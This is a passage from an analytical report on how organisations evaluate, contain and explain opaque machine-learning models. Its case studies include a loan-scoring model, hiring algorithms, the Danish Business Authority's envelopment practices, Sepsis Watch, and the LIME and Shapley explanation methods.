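Deleting the leads with scores near 500 also made the test easier than real use. The model would still receive such leads, and nobody could remove them, because most leads' credit scores are unknown. Suppose a fifth of the leads it marks as above 500 come from the deleted range, and only half of those are actually above 500. The precision then falls to 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 50, or about 71 per cent. Max admitted that the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

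The business team disliked the numbers and could not see how the model had produced them. Max, who had used a neural network, described the algorithm in detail, but AutoServe's project manager, Bart, found the formulas overwhelming. Bart also felt the data scientists were asking only whether the team liked the numbers, not inviting it to evaluate the model. Most business staff at DeepNetwork cared less about how an algorithm works in general than about why the model had made a particular decision. Max could not tell them why, and considered it "not that important". He said people use stock-market charts without knowing how they work. But traders soon find out whether a chart has lost them money, and AutoServe did not yet have such feedback on the model.

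Martin's answer was "implicit trust with explicit verification". He could tell the business which algorithm a model used, what its strengths and weaknesses were, and that the team had run a ten-fold validation. This means splitting the data into ten parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the other nine. He could not explain why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He wanted the business to accept the lack of an explanation for the moment and run a pilot, and he was willing to call the project a failure if the pilot showed no benefit.

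The business team refused even the pilot, and Max went back to work on his model. Passi and Jackson attribute the refusal to the missing explanations. Bart's complaints suggest that the numbers mattered too, but the case doesn't show how much each contributed. Scores alone did not decide which models got a trial. The churn model got a trial with a score of about 30 per cent and a list that its users recognised, while the loan model was turned down at 76 per cent. The tasks and businesses were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

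### Rerunning the analysis and arguing about it

Passi and Jackson sort the checks they saw into two kinds of audit. In *algorithmic witnessing*, data scientists retrace the technical steps and reproduce a model and its results. Passi and Jackson adapt the term from the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, who studied how early experimental scientists persuaded people who had not been in the room. Standard methods and conventional reporting let readers act as "virtual witnesses". In *deliberative accountability*, people with different expertise judge the system together, each by their own criteria, and negotiate what its results mean for the organisation.

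The loan project shows why a team needs both. Another data scientist could have rerun Max's code, got 76 per cent and found no mistake, because the rerun would have repeated the deletion. Somebody who knew the business had to ask whether the leads near 500 mattered. Such questions were not easy to ask at DeepNetwork, which emphasized documenting code much more than recording why people had removed data or chosen a model. Passi and Jackson tried to change this during the fieldwork by starting a record of decisions.

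Deliberation also stopped one error early. Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for these loans earned over $5,000 a month. He thought this was noise and wanted to fix it before going further. "Don't fix anything, please!" said Martin, and DeepNetwork's chief technology officer pointed out that such applicants might have run up debts or filed for bankruptcy, which Max could not have learned by rerunning the code.

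But business teams sometimes accepted results because a senior person had produced them, rather than because of the evidence, and data scientists trusted a dataset more if it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer. When a score disappointed people, they broke it down into kinds of error, but they often took a satisfactory score at face value. A team with that habit will find many of the mistakes that make its model look worse but miss those that make it look better.

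### Bankers who stopped asking

AutoServe's staff wanted an explanation that Max could not give them. Some groups in an investment bank did not look for one, though colleagues in other groups understood the algorithms in their tools. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) is a two-year study of how four groups there used software that structures and processes financial data. Anthony found that bankers could carry out *validating practices*, actions that confirm whether an analysis is trustworthy, without understanding the calculations behind the analysis.

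Financial analyses are hard to check directly. An engineer can compare a model of a bridge with the physical bridge. Anthony (2018), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, a dissertation that draws on the same fieldwork, asks how bankers validate results when they have no such physical mechanism, or a theoretical one, to rely on. The tools also contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves. For example, a simple way to value a business that pays out an amount C next year is

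V = C / (r − g)

where r is the return that investors require and g is the yearly growth of the payments. If C is $100 million and r is 8 per cent, growth of 2 per cent gives a value of about $1.67 billion, and growth of 3 per cent gives $2 billion. If the software fills in g by default, a setting that nobody discussed can move the result by a third of a billion dollars. Both answers look reasonable.

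In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the tools, while only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both took the algorithms for granted. A setting like g could easily go unnoticed there, because only juniors saw it, while seniors had to defend the results.

In the remaining groups, juniors interpreted the analyses as well as assembling them, and seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Anthony calls this co-construction. Bankers in these groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect a result. Whether people in the same bank understood their tools depended on how they divided the work, which fits the view that people create some of the opacity themselves.

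Blackboxing affected the bankers' analyses and held back the juniors' expertise, which had consequences for their careers. The harm could grow as those juniors become seniors, because a partitioned group may eventually have nobody who could question a default. However, this evidence comes from only four groups in one bank, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of deals they handled. The differences between their analyses also don't show whose valuations were more accurate.

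### A hiring system meant to do without experts

Developers sometimes want to keep experts' familiar judgements out of a model. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of the development of a machine-learning system for hiring at a large international organisation. The developers expected data to reveal truths that human experts had missed, so they set out to get the experts "out the loop". But they also needed the system to be relevant to the people who did the hiring. Working on it made both groups reflect on how they knew what they knew, and the developers went back and forth between excluding expertise and including it. They ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

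In *Hiring Algorithms*, the same researchers (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) studied a similar tool in use at a multinational with almost 200,000 employees. Over seven months, they observed 726 hours of work around the company's graduate recruitment, which drew more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 places. A supplier provided computer games and video interviews, which it claimed measured over 150 skills and traits. The company's AI team used current employees' results to build an algorithm that gave each applicant a percentage match with its top performers.

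The pilot had only 40 top performers, whom the company chose by their appraisal scores. With so few people and 150 traits, some traits will distinguish the top performers by luck. Even if no trait were related to performance, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would pick out seven or eight of them on average. And if managers write the appraisals, an algorithm trained on them may learn what managers like.

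The pilot found that human assessors tended to choose extraverts, whereas the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The human resources (HR) team had worried about biased assessors before it considered AI, and took this as confirmation. HR managers repeated the finding at every final selection panel, where it impressed the senior managers. As in the churn meeting, a result persuaded people because it fitted what they already believed.

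People trusted the tool less once they had to use its scores. The HR team had planned to reject everyone below a fixed threshold, but made exceptions for programmes with few applicants and for candidates who missed by a point. A sales manager was furious that the tool had ruled out an intern whom the manager had already seen do well. Other managers feared they would be "cloning people", and some began to look for qualities the tool did not measure.

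In spring 2019 the head of the AI team presented results showing that human assessors had rejected applicants with match scores as high as 92 per cent. The HR manager wondered whether the AI assessment worked, and the head of the AI team asked whether the human assessment did. They could only compare the two judgements with each other, because they had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job. A radiologist who disagrees with an opaque tool about a scan is in a similar position until a biopsy or a later scan shows which was right.

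The company had nearly run a useful test by accident. Some recruiters started using the algorithm later than others, so one group of applicants reached the next stage without it. The head of the AI team regarded this as contaminated data, but it could show what happened to people the algorithm would have rejected. One of them received an offer for a sales programme in Spain but declined it, so the company never saw that person's work. To settle the argument, the company would have had to hire some low scorers and compare their later performance with that of high scorers, preferably as judged by managers who did not know the scores.

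Hybrid practices also depend on access to experts, which developers can't take for granted. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran) draws on four years of fieldwork at a fashion company to compare two projects by the same AI developers. The developers had no authority over the staff whose knowledge they needed, and they succeeded in drawing on that knowledge in only one of the projects. They did better where it was clear whose job a task was, the task was central to that job, and people all did it in much the same way. Because the same developers worked on both projects, their personal skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

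Experts may also have good reason to hesitate. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024) concluded in a later book chapter, *Hiring algorithms*, that HR professionals who work with AI may gain influence over managers who value its outputs, but lose opportunities to develop and apply their own expertise. Anthony's junior bankers lost similar opportunities. If that expertise fades, the organisation loses one of its few independent checks on the model.

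### When nobody can say why a tool fails

Opacity helped to stop the loan model before its pilot, but it helped to keep a project going in a Finnish public organisation. For *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) spent nearly a year and a half following a team that was developing a tool based on a language model. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, the tool was meant to help claims specialists navigate scattered and constantly changing guidance on welfare benefits. Its answers were not accurate, precise or consistent enough, but development continued through repeated rounds of testing.

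Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five concerned the tool itself: efficiency, cost savings, employees' well-being, fairness to citizens, and demand for it. The other four concerned the way of working, and presented speed, boldness and experimentation as virtues and setbacks as a normal part of learning. Efficiency, well-being and fairness were especially persuasive together because they appealed to managers, staff and the public, and suited the values of a Nordic welfare state.

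None of these is evidence that the tool works, and most of the promised benefits require it to work. A claims specialist who has to check every answer against the original guidance saves little time and is probably no less tired. Citizens do not get fairer decisions from a tool that answers the same question differently on different days.

When an answer was wrong, the fault could lie in the model, the documents, the wording of the question or the way the specialist used the reply. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026), a shorter account of the study, argues that people who can't say why a system fails also find it hard to say what would be a decisive reason to stop. Responsibility shifted towards the users, who supposedly needed better prompts, more training and greater "AI readiness". Some of this may have been fair, since language models depend on the documents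 and questions that people give them. But a team can test whether users are at fault without knowing how the model works. It can take 200 questions with known answers, have its best people write the prompts and tidy the documents, and count the remaining errors, which are not the users' fault.

The team also had reason to hope that a better language model from outside would soon solve its problems. That hope was disappointed several times during the fieldwork. Models have kept improving, and a newer one might well do this job, but people can use the same hope to justify continuing with any tool, however poor.

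AutoServe's business staff used their power to refuse a pilot. The Finnish claims specialists seem to have had less power. They worked under strict routines and could tolerate little risk, while the innovators kept control of the tool's development and allied themselves with managers and consultants. Agreement that a project should continue is weak evidence about the tool if the people who would have to rely on it cannot stop the project.

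### When does agreement track reliability?

Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when they draw on separate knowledge. Suppose each of two reviewers would approve a bad model 30 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, both will approve it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they look at the same chart and have the same experience, the figure may stay close to 30 per cent. Parth and Charles worked for the same business and judged the same list, so the second opinion added little to the first. By contrast, the people who stopped Max from altering the salary data knew something about borrowers that he did not.

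Even independent reviewers can share a mistaken belief, so Martin's "explicit verification" matters more than the trust that precedes it. But a pilot needs careful design. In the churn project, a customer whom the model flags may get a call, feel better about the service and stay. The prediction then counts as wrong, even though it led to the result the business wanted. If the churn rate falls during the pilot, the cause may be the calls, the season or a price cut.

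The usual remedy is to choose at random which flagged customers get a call. Say the model flags 1,000 customers, of whom 30 per cent would leave if left alone, and staff call half of them. About 150 of the 500 who get no call will leave. If the calls prevent one departure in five, about 120 of the 500 who are called will leave. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one pilot in thirty, so the business could be fairly confident that the calls had helped. To find out whether the model contributed, it would also have to call customers whom the analysts had picked without the model, and compare the two groups.

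In a pilot like this, staff must act on a model before they have much reason to trust it, and AutoServe's team would not accept that. A less demanding test would have required no trust. Max's network could have scored every new lead for a month while AutoServe went on selling leads as before. If the lenders then reported which applicants they had financed, both sides could have compared the scores with the loans. The comparison would have included leads near 500, the kind Max had deleted, and tested the belief that a score above 500 results in a loan.

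## How do organisations contain a model they cannot explain?

A month of silent scoring would have shown AutoServe how well Max's network did on that month's leads. AutoServe would still have had to decide what to do with a lead unlike any in the test, and who could switch the network off. An organisation has to make these decisions before it deploys a model it cannot explain.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, borrows the term "envelopment" from robotics for this approach. The envelope of an industrial robot is the space its arm can reach, and factories mark that space on the floor so that people stay out of it. Enveloping a model means limiting where it operates, what it learns from, what it receives and what it may do, so that people can use it safely without explaining it. Robbins takes the example of a dishwasher from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A dishwasher works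 well because it does its job inside a closed box. A humanoid robot at the sink might mistake a tablet computer for a plate or scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush, and it would share the kitchen with people.

### Five things to know about a model

According to Robbins, people need to know five things before they can build an envelope:

- the boundary, or the situations in which the model operates (one floor of a home, for a robot vacuum cleaner)
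- the training data
- the inputs, from sensors, files or people
- the outputs the model can produce, including unwanted ones
- the function, or what the model is for

A model's possible inputs and outputs have to be judged together. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, can only output a legal move, so Robbins remarks that it could receive live video from security cameras all over the world and still do no harm. A driverless car may meet any combination of weather, cyclists and muddy signs, and a single steering error can kill someone. Robbins argues that using a machine is unethical if the right envelope, meaning the limits within which it operates, would be too hard or too costly to build.

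Robbins also discusses Cortis, a program that checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It outputs only yes or no, so Robbins can go through every outcome. A false alarm may send out an ambulance unnecessarily. If the program misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins reasons, the caller is no worse off than without it. But an operator who has come to rely on the program may take a "no" as reassurance, which would leave the caller worse off.

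Envelopment does not make every opaque model acceptable. Robbins thinks someone who is refused a loan deserves reasons, so an opaque model should not make that decision. A model can also be safely enveloped and still perform its task poorly. The envelope may also harm people, since a road that suits driverless cars perfectly would be closed to cyclists and pedestrians.

### Inside the Danish Business Authority

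Robbins's argument is conceptual. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) studies a working organisation, the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees. The agency keeps a register of about 809,000 companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab, which builds prototypes with the agency's case workers, who handle filings. A steering committee decides which prototypes go into use, and outside consultants install and maintain them.

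The researchers interviewed staff between August 2018 and October 2020, including everyone in the lab, and gave them pseudonyms. One researcher spent about every other working day at the agency, which paid for half of his doctoral position. This arrangement gave the study unusually good access, but it also tied him to the organisation they were studying.

The lab had eight projects. Two used neural networks, one to find signatures on the documents that establish a company and the other to check companies' industry codes, a quarter of which were wrong. Four used models made of many decision trees to estimate the risk of fraud, bankruptcy and two kinds of accounting violation. The other two were for reading identity documents and recommending content on the agency's website.

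The lab trained the signature model on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, and it added a filter that stops other images before they reach the model. It did this because an outside tester had given the model a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The model's only outputs were the probabilities that a document had a physical signature, a digital signature or no signature, and none of these meant that the image was not a document.

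Asatiani and colleagues connect such limits to the principle of requisite variety, from W. Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics. In their version, a robot is a risk to its surroundings if it can meet more situations there than its logic can distinguish. An organisation can reduce this risk by building a more capable model or by limiting the number of situations the model meets, as the filter does.

The agency also divides work among many small programs. Each does one narrow job and runs largely independently, so staff can contain a failure in one while the rest keep working. Jason, a team leader at the lab, described this as "feeding the dragon" one biscuit at a time. Small programs are easier to test, but their errors can still add up. If a filing passes through five programs that are each right 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right for about 90 per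 cent of filings.

To control the training data, the agency does not let its models learn while in use. A model that adjusted itself after every filing might treat the same document differently in March and in May, so test results would soon be out of date. The lab trains a model, freezes it and accepts that it "will not become smart until we retrain it". According to *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, an earlier article by the same researchers, the lab had about 6,000 labelled documents, kept some back for testing and asked specialists whether these were representative.

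Case workers help decide when a model needs retraining and take part in it. This is meant to control the data, but it can also help them understand the model. William, a case worker with little technical background, said that training a model and seeing what came out had made it much easier to understand.

The identity-document project had trouble with its inputs because people photographed their passports in any light and against any background. The lab used an existing software library, PassportEye, which gave very bad results at first because it was sensitive to the angle of the picture. The lab then rotated each image until the result was more reliable. Thomas, a data scientist, said such problems were a risk of importing a library instead of writing one.

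Asatiani and colleagues found no discussion of function envelopes, probably because the law had already fixed the purpose of each system. Such an envelope could still matter for the bankruptcy model. Advisers outside the agency use the model to find struggling companies and offer help, and the agency takes no responsibility for the consequences. A bank could use the same score to decide whom to refuse credit. David, who works for the advisers' network, said that partner organisations pass the model on only with training and documentation. These may prevent misunderstandings, but they do not physically stop anyone from using the score for another purpose.

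The researchers call envelopment "sociotechnical" because people have to set, maintain and renegotiate the limits. No interviewee described a purely technical limit. The researchers had not expected to find envelopment at the agency and applied Robbins's scheme only after two rounds of sorting the interview material, so they are less likely to have forced the scheme onto the evidence. However, its categories overlap. The toy filter, for example, could count as a boundary or an input envelope. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a classification. The researchers could not determine from interviews and documents how many errors the limits prevented.

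### An answer that anyone can check

A neural network was acceptable for finding signatures because a person can check the answer at a glance. If someone calls to ask why the agency rejected a document, the case worker can reply, "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." Nobody has to defend the network's calculations, because the model only directs the case worker's attention, and the rejection is based on the document and the law that requires a signature.

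Fraud is not visible at a glance, so for new company registrations the lab wanted a model that would let case workers see which factors mattered most. It compared several kinds of model, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, performed best. James, the lab's chief data scientist, said they decided against a deep neural network because it would be too complex to explain. Yet Asatiani and colleagues cite gradient boosting as a technique that makes decision trees far more difficult to explain. Case workers could see which factors weighed most in the agency's "explainable" model, which is much less than a full account of how it reached a score.

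In most of the agency's projects, a more transparent model performed almost as well. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before they envelop a black box, and they cite Rudin's argument that one often exists. Jason said that the agency used neural networks only where there was "low impact or an otherwise objective relation to falseness", meaning where mistakes do little harm or people can easily see them.

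The agency also has a legal reason to leave the final decision to a person. It can dissolve companies, and may have to defend a dissolution in court. Jason said that because a human is always involved, the law requires the agency to present only that human's decision. The lab also wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution. Otherwise a model could influence many decisions without appearing in the court documents.

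A quick check can catch errors only in the documents that someone looks at. Asatiani and colleagues write that a case worker always verifies a model's suggested decision. The earlier article describes a narrower routine for signatures. Case workers check documents that the model marks as incomplete or classifies with low confidence, and the rest go on to the next stage. If the narrower account is right, an unsigned document can get through when the model is confident and wrong, even if case workers catch every error in the documents they check. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

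### What does a lower threshold cost?

The model gives each filing a probability that the signature is missing, and case workers check every filing above a threshold. The number of unsigned documents that get through depends partly on that threshold. As an invented example, suppose the agency receives 10,000 filings, of which 500 are unsigned.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Filings flagged | 800 | 2,000 |
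| Unsigned filings caught | 480 | 498 |
| Unsigned filings missed | 20 | 2 |
| Signed filings flagged | 320 | 1,502 |
| Checks per unsigned filing caught | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The agency makes an average of four checks for each unsigned filing it finds, but lowering the threshold adds 1,200 checks and finds only 18 more unsigned filings, or about 67 checks for each additional one. If a check takes 30 seconds, that is about 33 minutes per additional filing, which may well be worthwhile. If the model were looking for fraud and each check took an hour, one person would need nearly two working weeks to find each additional case. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if finding one more fault is worth the time spent on 67 checks.

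For some models, the agency's data scientists suggest a threshold and case workers can raise or lower it. Case workers can also "mute" a model. They muted one after finding its output useless, and the lab took it down for retraining. Jason thought these powers had done a lot to make staff accept the technology. The Finnish claims specialists seem to have had no comparable powers. Muting works only if staff can still do the job without the model. In this example they would have to check all 10,000 filings, five times as many as with the low threshold.

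Case workers can easily tell when they have set a threshold too low, because they have to make all the unnecessary checks, but they may never find out that it is too high, because nobody opens the filings the model misses. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to check a random sample of the filings it did not flag. With the high threshold, 20 of the 9,200 unflagged filings are unsigned, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. With the low threshold, a sample of the same size would probably contain none.

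### Sepsis Watch

Developers at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to contain a model called Sepsis Watch, which uses a neural network to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from their electronic record. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill, often within hours. Nobody could quickly check the model's answers, because sepsis has no single test, blood cultures take a day or more, and specialists often disagree about whether a patient has it.

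*The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes the project before its launch, based on an anthropologist's interviews and observations. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives the developers' account of the launch and the work behind it. Elish co-wrote the second paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

The team did not try to explain the model's scores. One researcher told Elish that "the human body is a black box", too. This is a weak defence, because ignorance about the body does not make ignorance about a tool any safer. A better reason is that the treatment for sepsis does not depend on how it developed, so the hospital could act on an alert without knowing the reason behind it. An unexplained alert would be much less useful for cardiogenic shock, where the heart cannot pump enough blood, because the treatment depends on the cause. The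 agency could do without an explanation for signatures because people could check the answer.

The team wanted to avoid the problems of an earlier warning system, which produced more than 100 pop-up alerts a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications. In Sepsis Watch, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the scores on an iPad and calls the emergency doctor about any patient with a risk above 60 per cent or with signs that already meet the criteria for sepsis. Only the doctor can decide on treatment. At the 60 per cent threshold, about one alert in five was correct. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review of such systems, reports an average of seven high-risk patients a day. At that rate, five or six calls a day would be unnecessary.

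The nurses soon began opening the patient's chart before they called a doctor, so that they could present the whole case and answer questions. The designers had not planned this step. Sendak and colleagues concluded that clinical decisions needed an explanation but the model's outputs did not, and that it took people considerable work to get from an output to a decision. The nurses could not say why the score was high, but they could find reasons in the chart to take it seriously or to doubt it.

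The developers told Elish that they had to be "even more rigorous" in testing because nobody could interpret the model. They compared it with other methods on past patients, then ran it for three months before launch without using it in patient care, which is the kind of test AutoServe could have run. They registered a clinical trial with outcomes specified in advance, and discussed turning the system off if care did not improve. An outside board monitored safety, and a committee of doctors, nurses and managers met every month to deal with staff concerns.

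The team also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which in effect sets limits on how the model should be used. It names the data used to test the model and defines the output as the probability that a patient will meet sepsis criteria within four hours. It tells staff to use the model to pick out patients for further assessment, not to diagnose them, and warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. It also states that the model does not explain high scores, and that the hospital should stop using it if clinical staff raise concerns or its performance worsens.

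Sendak and colleagues wrote before the trial had produced results, so their account describes how staff came to use the system but can't show whether more patients survived. The trial's registry entry, Duke University's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, now lists the trial as completed, but that alone doesn't show that patients benefited.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared patient outcomes at two emergency departments before and after they introduced another neural network that predicts sepsis. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, though other changes over the same period could account for some of the fall. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported alerting a doctor, which they did in about 55 per cent of cases. This suggests that the benefit depended on what staff did with the score.

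### When the hospital or the world changes

A model may perform differently at another hospital even if its documented envelope looks the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a newer version of a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's performance varied considerably between institutions and many of its alerts were false, despite seemingly good results of 0.82 to 0.92 on the usual measure for such models. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it.

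A model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 patients are about to develop sepsis, a model that flags 16 of them and only 10 per cent of the others produces 114 alerts, of which 98 are false. Hospitals often adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, so the study recommends local validation.

The Duke team expected to revalidate Sepsis Watch before using it elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and reported the results in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, calls its performance across health systems strong and notes that such results remain uncommon.

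The conditions a model works in can also change, even if the model stays where it is. Daniel, a case worker at the Danish agency, recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud. Some colleagues wanted a model that would find more cases just like those they had already seen, but by then the same fraudsters were selling flowers or making computers. An input filter cannot solve this problem. It can reject a picture of a toy, which looks nothing like a document, but a fraudulent flower shop may file normal paperwork.

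The agency decided not to let models learn while in use, which makes the problem worse because a frozen model keeps looking for bakeries until somebody retrains it. A model that learned continuously might adapt sooner, but it might also pick up errors or biases before anyone noticed. Freezing the model is the better choice only if someone is responsible for noticing when it has gone out of date. At the agency, case workers evaluate the models and the consultants look after the technology. At Duke, the developers kept responsibility themselves under the motto "we built it, we own it", and put a 55-inch monitor in their office to show the live scores.

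Written limits also help people who take over a model from colleagues who have left. If the agency recorded why it added a document filter, a later team would know the risks of removing it. But someone has to keep the record up to date, or it will describe limits that no longer apply.

### Models without a natural boundary

Robbins's approach explicitly excludes general AI, which would accept unlimited inputs and perform many different tasks. In 2019 Robbins thought no such machine would arrive soon. Teams now build products on language models that accept almost any text and can write almost anything in reply. A team that rents one usually cannot inspect its training data, so several of the five things on Robbins's list are unknown or unlimited from the start.

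The team can still limit what the model can output in a particular use. Suppose the Danish agency sent complaints to a rented language model and asked which of five queues each belonged in. Ordinary code could reject any answer except the five queue names, so the worst result would be a complaint in the wrong queue. As with AlphaGo, the possible outputs would be safe even though the team did not know how the model worked.

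Robbins might not accept this arrangement. Robbins argues that people should judge a driverless car, which contains many algorithms, as a whole, but that the manufacturer should also know the limits of every component. A rented language model would probably fail that requirement. The requirement seems too strict for sorting complaints, since staff can move a misplaced complaint to the right queue, but it is more reasonable for a car, where nobody can undo a crash.

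Under the more practical test in the earlier article on the Danish agency, an organisation may use a black box if its opacity adds almost no danger to people, no law requires an explanation, and the organisation can keep its effects internal and have humans control its output. The complaint sorter could meet all three conditions. A language model that wrote and sent the replies would not, because its letters would leave the agency and might, for example, give a company the wrong deadline. Code could check a letter's length or search it for forbidden phrases, but nobody could list every letter the model might write. A case worker could approve each letter before it went out, but would have to compare it with the file and the law, which takes far longer than looking for a signature. An agent that could also change the company's register entry would need limits on its actions as well as its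 letters.

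## Do explanation tools help the people who build and run these systems?

Envelopment lets an organisation use a model without explaining it. Many teams also try to explain a model's outputs using explanation tools, which are software that produces a human-readable account of an output after the fact. Two of the most widely used methods, LIME and Shapley values, can work by changing a model's inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers who study the internals of large models instead examine what the network itself computes.

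### A simple model near one case

LIME, which dates from 2016, stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time by fitting a simple model to the black box's answers near that case. If a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.8, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It makes many copies of the applicant's record and changes some of the values in each.
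2. It has the black box score every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
5. It presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

If f is the black box, g the simple model and π(z) the weight of copy z, LIME looks for the g that makes this as small as possible:

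Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty that grows as g becomes more complicated.

The explanation can change depending on how far someone lets the copies differ from the original. Suppose the lender's model gives 0.2 to anyone with a credit score below 500 and 0.8 to everyone else, and the applicant's credit score is 520. If the copies range from 510 to 530, they all get 0.8, and LIME reports that the credit score makes no difference. If the copies are spread evenly from 470 to 570 and weighted equally, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.08 for every ten points, so the credit score looks important. Neither explanation shows the jump at 500, which the applicant would probably most like to know about.

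LIME's copies are also random, so a second run may give a different answer. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" and said its results varied a lot from run to run. The same person found Shapley values more consistent, but added, "I'm not saying that's good enough."

### Dividing a score among the features

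Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together. Explanation tools that use them treat the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a model's output is 10 with no features, 30 with feature A alone, 20 with B alone, and 60 with both. How much A contributes depends on whether it comes before or after B, so the method averages over both orders:

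| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| B, then A | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 and B receives 20, which add up to the rise of 50. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output with only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

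Most models need a value for every input, so a tool cannot just leave a feature out. It usually fills the gap with values from other cases, and the choice of those cases affects the result. The number of possible sets of features also doubles with each added feature. Twenty features make about a million sets, and 60 make more than a billion billion, so the software estimates each feature's contribution instead of calculating it exactly. SHAP, a free Python package, is a popular way to do this.

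Shapley values are also easy to misread. A's value is 30, but removing A would lower the output by 40, from 60 to 20.

### Who in a firm sees the explanations?

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is based on interviews with about 50 people in some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The rest described how their organisations used them, and most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. The sample therefore probably favours organisations that take explanation seriously.

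Even in these firms, the explanations were usually for the engineers who had built the model. Five of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list served engineers. The others served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight served the people the models were used to assess.

Explanation tools did help engineers find faults. One company analysed video of drivers' faces and trained a detector for raised cheeks. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that the detector was responding to the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can see that mistake at once, but each heat map covers a single image, and the company had 100 million video frames and no useful way to combine the maps.

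An insurer had less success with a method that finds the past cases that most influenced a prediction. The insurer wanted to show customers which earlier drivers had affected their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. Many of the drivers it picked out were also extreme cases that influenced everybody's premium, not people who resembled the customer.

Organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it agreed with their experts. Agreement doesn't show that a model is good, because a poor model can also produce a list of features that experts recognise. The list that persuaded DeepNetwork's analysts has the same weakness. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the model, the explanation tool or the expert could be wrong.

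One firm that worked with lenders hoped eventually to give applicants explanations such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which nobody can act on. A counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have altered the result, is often more useful. It might say that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. But the tool has to search for a change that is possible in real life, and Bhatt and colleagues found that existing methods often produced only rough approximations.

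### Winning over colleagues

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, found through acquaintances and their contacts. Almost everyone wanted explanations to trust their own models, but many said persuading other people came first. One engineer described interpretability as "about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model".

The data scientist who found LIME volatile had spent years giving plots and other material to the bank's auditors, lawyers and compliance staff. As they came to trust the work, the team gained more freedom over which models it used and how closely it had to monitor them. The interviews don't show whether the plots were accurate, so the bank may have saved unnecessary effort or relaxed its checks because of misleading plots. A design manager at another company worried about people who trust AI because everyone around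 them seems to, and then build "assumptions on top of assumptions".

Some interviewees used explanations to look for problems. A consultant said that a model's most important features were usually banal, but that a business might learn something new from the fifth or sixth. The design manager wanted to be able to ask a model what it would do in other situations, much like the poking and prodding that Hopkins and Booth's interviewees described.

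But a tool that explains the model may miss a fault elsewhere in the system. One lead data scientist described the "grueling" work of finding out whether an error came from the model or from the software around it, where someone might, for instance, have reused old settings. In such a case, an explanation tool would describe the model correctly but not reveal the cause of the error.

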